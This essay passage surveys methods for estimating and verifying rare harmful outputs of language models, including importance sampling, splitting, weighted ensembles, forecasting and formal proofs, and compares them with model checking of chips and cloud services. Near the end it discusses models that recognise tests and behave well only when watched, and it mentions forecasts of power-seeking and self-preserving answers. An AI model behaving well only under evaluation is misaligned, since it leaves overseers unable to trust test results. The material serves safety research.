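None of the projects in the first table reported a controlled comparison, in which two equally skilled teams would get the same design and the same amount of time, with one team testing it and the other modelling it. SCI comes closest, because its simulations had used the same checks as the model checker. The low number of escaped bugs in the Core i7's execution cluster is weaker evidence, because the other clusters did different work.

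Compilers provide another partial comparison. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, an average of about 30 per compiler. Only 11 were in CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness. But each compiler's count also depends on its features and on how intensively the researchers tested it. Even a fair count would compare only the finished compilers, so it would not show whether CompCert's developers could have done as well by spending the same years on testing.

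## Rare failures inside a trained model

A model checker can verify the software around a language model by assuming that the model might reply with anything, but this doesn't show how often the model will reply with something harmful. A trained model has no design to check, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model does well on average. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that such a model can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs.

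They state the problem as follows. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, M the model, and C a test that gives 1 if an output has the property of concern and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D,

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. Rare-event estimation tries to answer a question that TLC can't, namely how often a failure will happen.

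### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose a model's true probability of failure on a random input is 10⁻⁹. A test of a million random inputs then has a 99.9% chance of producing no failures. By the 3/N rule, a test with no failures supports only an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which is 3,000 times the true rate. A model with a failure rate of 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly give the same result.

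Measuring the failure rate takes even more samples than seeing one failure. If N samples each fail with probability p, the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(Np). For a one-in-a-billion failure, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 billion runs of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, such a failure would occur two or three times a day.

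That assumes users' messages resemble the test inputs. Wu and Hilton add that a rare input can become much more common after a model's release, especially if someone is looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure. If an input has probability p(x) under D and q(x) under the new distribution, a failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

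Suppose each input is three words, each chosen at random from a list of 1,000, and the model fails on one of the billion combinations. A new distribution that picks each of the three words that cause the failure one time in ten will produce the failure about once in 1,000 samples. Each failure then has a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one, or 10⁻⁹/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Ten thousand samples should contain about ten failures, with a total weight of 10⁻⁵, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

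It is hard to know which words to favour. Wu and Hilton tried two methods that use gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the model's score for the output of interest. The simpler one makes a token more likely at a given position if it tends to raise that score. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss failures that need two particular tokens together. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and visiting high-scoring inputs more often, so it can find such combinations.

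They tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and pieces of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind through each model. They selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each method to 65,536 runs.

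### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling doesn't work if it can't find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. No feasible search would find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶ for that hash.

Activation extrapolation is meant for such cases. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The method estimates how often they would take values that cause the failure, without finding an input that produces those values. The main version works as follows:

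1. Run n random inputs and record the activations just before the model scores each possible next token.
2. Choose a direction in which the activations would have to move for the model to output the target token.
3. Split each set of activations into the part along this direction and everything else.
4. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
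5. Count the fraction that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 runs, step 4 gives 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose a failure needs a particular first part and a particular second part, each of which occurs once in 30,000 runs. The sample will contain about two of each, but probably no run with both. Recombining the parts gives about four failures in 4.3 billion combinations, close to the true rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. This works only if the two parts are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

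In Wu and Hilton's tests, both forms of importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. A cruder extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the model's scores, was hardly better than plain sampling. The simpler form of importance sampling did best on the smaller models, and the other form, which uses a random walk, did best on the larger ones. Because the ranking changed between one layer and four, these tests are a poor guide to which method would work best on a commercial model.

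The comparison also used information that nobody would have in practice. Some methods often estimated zero, which the error measure couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that those probabilities are what the methods are supposed to find.

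### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu's own method, published in July 2026, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. Their measure of progress is the gap between the model's score for the target token and its highest score for any other token. With round numbers for illustration, the method works like this:

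1. Start with 1,000 sets of activations typical of random inputs.
2. Keep the 100 with the best scores and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, several times, rejecting any change that takes it below the current threshold. Favour activations that resemble ordinary ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activations would produce the target token, then multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

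The method changes activations instead of text because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Webb and colleagues had used splitting in 2019 on image classifiers, whose inputs they could adjust directly.

Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and target tokens as Wu and Hilton. Whether activation extrapolation or splitting did better depended on how they scored errors. Wu and Hilton's measure was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it did better than splitting on this measure. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the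 rarest tokens.

Splitting relies on a fitted description of ordinary activations, and where the fit was poor, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs, some estimates were far too low. It can also count activations that no actual text would produce. The "true" probabilities are uncertain too for events this rare, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

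### Weighted ensembles

The methods above vary the input and have the model always choose its top-scoring token. In ordinary use, a language model usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt may get a thousand harmless replies and then a harmful one. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method for estimating the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The method comes from physics, where researchers use it to simulate rare events such as proteins binding.

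Suppose a model has written the openings of 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01. Ninety-eight are cheerful, and in the other two a character has made a threat. Plain sampling would finish each story once. A weighted ensemble instead writes 50 continuations for each group. The cheerful continuations share a weight of 0.98, or 0.0196 each, and the threatening ones share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the threatening continuations and none of the cheerful ones turn out toxic, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. With plain sampling, both threatening stories would probably end harmlessly, and the estimate would be zero.

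The method regroups the stories in this way at several points. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, because each group keeps its total weight and the original model writes every word. A poor grouping only makes it noisier. The best versions grouped stories first by the model's activations and later by a classifier's toxicity score.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, in which a girl finds an old cabinet, about a million ordinary samples gave an estimate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a toxic story. With 14,336 samples per run, the method's two best versions gave average estimates of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs.

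The estimate's agreement with the reference figure to within 1% is mostly luck. Individual runs had a standard deviation of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself, and the reference figure rests on only 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of about 28%. The gain in efficiency is a better measure. The best version needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy, while grouping by toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many. A twofold reduction is useful, but it is too small to make one-in-a-billion events practical to estimate.

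The tests also included requests for harmful content to two modern models, with seven and eight billion parameters. In the main results for the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, the true probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and the best version's estimates were off by 14% to 26%. Failures this common would appear dozens or hundreds of times in ten thousand ordinary samples. So far, the tests of really rare events have used only very small models.

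### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examines how to predict how bad the worst query will be after release, using a much smaller set of test queries. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the behaviour they are studying. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing something dangerous. If the reply of interest is one specific sentence, they can compute p from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

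The method assumes that −ln p, where p is the worst query's probability of getting a harmful reply, falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third takes it to 6.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%. For 100,000 queries it is 4.1, or 1.7%. In practice, the method fits this trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

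Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then tested forecasts on Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

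Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do when acting freely.

The forecasts depend heavily on ten queries, and the largest test covered at most a thousandfold increase. More seriously, the method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to whatever works.

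### Proofs about neural networks

For some networks, a program can prove that no input in a given range causes a failure. It starts from the range of each input and calculates limits on every later value. The simplest calculation often gives limits that are too loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the limits to −0.5 and 0.5. The best programs track how values depend on one another and divide the problem into smaller cases until they settle every case or run out of time.

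Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this has come. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in artificial problems designed to catch mistakes in the competing programs, to an image classifier with 138 million. Typical properties were:

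- An aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons never gives certain kinds of advice in given situations.
- An image classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a particular one by at most a set amount per pixel.
- A network that predicts settings for an electricity grid stays within limits on voltage and power.

These proofs are usually local, so a proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next. They also take a lot of computation, even for networks trained to make them easier. On six such image classifiers, the verification tool α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. One set of problems used transformers, the type of network found in language models, but with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another set, which also included transformers, used image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million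 parameters but only five inputs.

The proofs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many programs also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network rounds at every step when it runs, so a result very close to the limit may not hold. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require programs to produce proofs that others can check.

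*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that existing guarantees for large language models cover the software around the model, distributions of prompts or outputs, or particular tests and runs, but not the worst case of the transformer's own computation. *BEAVER* (2025) comes closer with a sound check of the output distributions of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It settles every token sequence whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. But any particular long reply is very improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a check is therefore probably most useful for failures that show up in the first few tokens.

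### What counts as harmful

A proof or an estimate needs an exact definition of failure, and "harmful output" doesn't have one. Whether a description of a poison is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know, and whether the description is correct. Researchers therefore measure something simpler. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence, and they note that this misses the same information in a different word order. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by studying how often a model's stories are unusually hard to read, which can be measured with a standard formula.

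A more general solution is to use another model as a judge. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs. This definition is precise, but GPT-4's answer can differ from whether the code actually has bugs. The difference is especially important for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, and one reply in a billion is really harmful, it will produce 10,000 false alarms for every true one. A method that searches for high scores will therefore mostly find false alarms.

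The definition of a failure can also change after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 on one prompt, the probability of a toxic story rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. They could reuse the samples from the weighted ensemble, and most versions of it gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference figure. Two methods that had learned to produce stories above the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low, because they rarely produced stories that scored between the two thresholds.

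### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI should provide mathematical guarantees of safety instead of relying on tests. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

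Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and can at best give guarantees about a rough approximation of what an AI system will do there. The Core i7's bugs support his objection. Several were missed despite correct proofs because the specification was wrong, and a processor is far easier to specify than a hospital or an economy. Proving that an AI system's medical advice is safe would require a mathematical model of the patient.

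One reply is that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. Engineers already write down the voltage limits of an electricity grid, and the verification competition included networks that have to stay within them. A world model can also be deliberately cautious. If it assumes only that a patient's blood pressure response to a drug falls within a wide range, a proof holds for every response in that range. But the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, and if it approves almost none, the system is safe but has no practical use.

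Developments in 2026 have weakened the objection that writing all these models and proofs would take too much expert labour. Specula's agents can model existing software far more cheaply than human experts can. Over two months, the AI coding tool Claude Code did most of the work on Vibecheck, the program that came second in the verification competition. Neither result answers Dickson's objection, though. Specula could correct its models by comparing them with running code, but nobody can replay an economy to find the errors in a model of it. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for an AI system that controls a well-understood machine than for a general-purpose assistant.

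### How far the analogy with chips and cloud services holds

Methods for estimating rare events come mostly from physics and statistics, not from model checking, so the comparisons below are inferences from the two bodies of work except where a source is cited.

Searching for failures instead of waiting for them carries over to trained models. TLC found DynamoDB's 35-step bug because it didn't depend on the bug turning up by chance, and splitting and weighted ensembles similarly concentrate on runs that are heading towards a failure. But TLC has almost certainly covered every state of its model when it finishes, whereas if importance sampling finds nothing, the failure may be absent or may depend on an input that gives the search nothing to follow, as in Wu and Hilton's hash example.

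Repairs are also less certain in a language model than in a specification. Munteanu could put the first S3 repair into his specification and see that it didn't work there. Developers often repair a language model by training it on the inputs that caused failures. Wu and Hilton report that the benefit generally transfers poorly to inputs found by other search methods, so the repaired model needs a new search, preferably by a different method.

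Newcombe and colleagues' advice to start by asking what needs to go right also applies to trained models, but only for tasks with a definite right answer. In the verification competition's language problems, a small classifier has to recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, and another model converted them into lists of numbers. The property to check is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. This property is clear and checkable, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

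A trained model has no short, readable design like the ones that made the earlier work possible. People modelling a file cache could leave out the contents of the files because they knew that the property they were checking didn't depend on them. Nobody can yet tell which of eight billion weights don't matter to a particular failure and remove them.

Some of the ways researchers simplify neural networks are riskier than the abstractions used in model checking. The bounds that a neural-network verifier calculates are like a sound abstraction: they may cause false alarms, but they won't hide a violation if the verifier is implemented correctly. Activation extrapolation is riskier because it assumes that two parts of the activations are independent. If they aren't, its estimate may be too high or too low, and the result doesn't show which.

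The number of states is a less fundamental difference than it seems. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible inputs of 30 tokens. Model checkers have handled very large numbers of states before, including 10³⁰ for Futurebus+, because the states had a regular structure that a small diagram could represent. Nobody has found a comparably compact description of what a large language model does.

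Small models are also harder to justify here. S3.mp's engineers could sometimes argue that adding more nodes wouldn't create new kinds of error. There is no such argument for applying results from a four-layer transformer to a commercial one, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale.

The most troubling difference is that a language model may be able to tell when someone is testing it. The Pentium divided the same way in Intel's laboratory as on Nicely's desk. Remote Agent did behave differently in flight, but only because its timing changed. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model will look for clues about whether it is in training and behave well only if it is. Models already show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew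 it was being evaluated. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave better because of it, but doesn't mean that it will.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations that it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, 10,000 test conversations will have only about a one in ten chance of producing any failures. The same number of real conversations will produce about ten. The 3/N rule fails here because the tests don't represent real use, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts would fail for the same reason. More test conversations of the same kind would mainly measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

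Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive after release, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident. This would turn the problem of models recognizing tests into one of estimating the probability of a rare event, but that probability might be far below 10⁻⁹, where existing methods are already unreliable. A proof that covers every input in a range avoids the problem, because it holds whether or not the model classifies an input as a test. Such proofs don't yet exist for the full computation of a large language model.
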